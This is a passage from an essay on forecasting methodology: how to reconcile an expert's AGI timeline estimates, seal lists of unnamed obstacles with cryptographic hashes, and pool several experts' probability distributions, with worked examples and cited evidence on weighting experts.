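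She says she had forgotten how late work on scientific invention would start. But she had also been thinking of a new training method that might make all the listed obstacles irrelevant, along with any hidden ones. Her median time for finding it is ten years at today's pace, again with an exponential distribution. Her long direct estimates came from a fear that research would not speed up at all. She now gives that a 50% chance and otherwise keeps the four-year doubling.

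With these changes, the median is 4.9 years and the 80% interval is 2.2 to 9.3 years. The possible shortcut makes early dates more likely, and the possibility of a constant pace makes late ones more likely. She accepts this as her final forecast, almost a year later than her direct median.

She made the changes after seeing the gap, so the close match with her first interval is not independent confirmation. An expert who wants to defend her first date can always find a probability to adjust. The interviewer should therefore keep all three forecasts and the reason for each change, so that readers can later see whether reconciliation helped.

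### When the obstacles stay unnamed

If the researcher had numbered her obstacles 1 to 4 instead of naming them, the calculation would have given the same result, and she would have revealed little that could help anyone build AGI. A single expert who has thought carefully about her list can therefore follow the 2023 suggestion to report time without naming obstacles.

Combining experts' lists is much harder when the obstacles are unnamed. Suppose two experts each report one obstacle that must certainly be solved, and each gives the time to solve it an exponential distribution with a median of three years. If they mean the same obstacle, the median wait is three years. If they mean different ones, the median is 5.3 years when researchers work on both at once and 7.3 years when they must solve one before starting the other. Choosing between these figures requires knowing what the obstacles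 are.

If experts don't name the obstacles, others also can't point out existing workarounds or score the forecast later. The anonymity in SHELF and IDEA doesn't help here, because it hides who said something but leaves what they said open to examination.

A sealed list would make later scoring possible. The expert writes down each obstacle, her estimates and what would count as a solution, then publishes a cryptographic hash of the document, which is a short code calculated from the text that would change if even one word did. When she releases the document, anyone can confirm that it is the original. She should add a long random string to the document before calculating the hash, or outsiders could test guesses such as "continual learning" until one matched. She must also commit to opening the list on a fixed date, because otherwise she could seal several and reveal only the most accurate.

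Until then, a sealed list doesn't help identify duplicate or unnecessary obstacles. A trusted intermediary could read every list, merge obstacles that match, question each expert about those that may not be necessary, and publish only the combined forecast. But the intermediary would hold the pooled list that the experts were trying not to create, and a leak could do more harm than any single disclosure. Outsiders would also have to trust the intermediary's judgement about which obstacles match. Sealing the merged list as well would at least let them check that judgement years later.

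### Combining several experts

Even with names, pooling obstacle lists can produce a forecast that no expert believes. Suppose ten experts each name a different obstacle that takes an exponentially distributed time to solve, with a median of three years. Each is certain that, of the ten, only their own must be solved to reach AGI. Work on all ten begins today.

| How the organiser combines them | Median wait |
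|---|---|
| Averages the ten experts' final distributions | 3 years |
| Treats all ten obstacles as necessary | 11.7 years |
| Gives each obstacle the experts' average chance of being necessary, 10% | 1.7 years |

The second method makes the wait longer whenever another expert adds an obstacle. The third gives a 35% chance that no obstacle is necessary, which all ten experts reject. A better approach is to share the list of obstacles but keep each expert's estimates separate. Every expert answers the questions about every obstacle, and the organiser runs one simulation per expert and averages the resulting distributions. Experts benefit from one another's ideas, and each forecast still reflects a consistent set of beliefs.

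The organiser should average the probabilities for each year, not the median dates. If one expert's median is 3 years and another's is 30, the medians average 16.5 years. If both distributions are exponential, averaging the probabilities gives a median of 7.8 years, because the first expert is confident of an early date and the second still gives one some chance.

Evidence from other fields supports combining whole distributions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 questions with known answers. Taking the median of the experts' combined, equally weighted distributions improved the forecasts by 46% over averaging their medians. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%, so most of the gain came without performance weights. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness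 of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that experts' single-number forecasts seem to have so many extreme errors that averaging more of them may not produce a more stable result.

Performance weights would be hard to apply to AGI. The organiser could use seed questions that settle within a year, such as benchmark scores or the length of software task that AI can complete. But one burst of progress would push most of the answers in the same direction, so a single surprise could make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, but it rejected up to 68% when the seed questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Equal weights are the safer choice until AI forecasters have answered many questions over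 several years.
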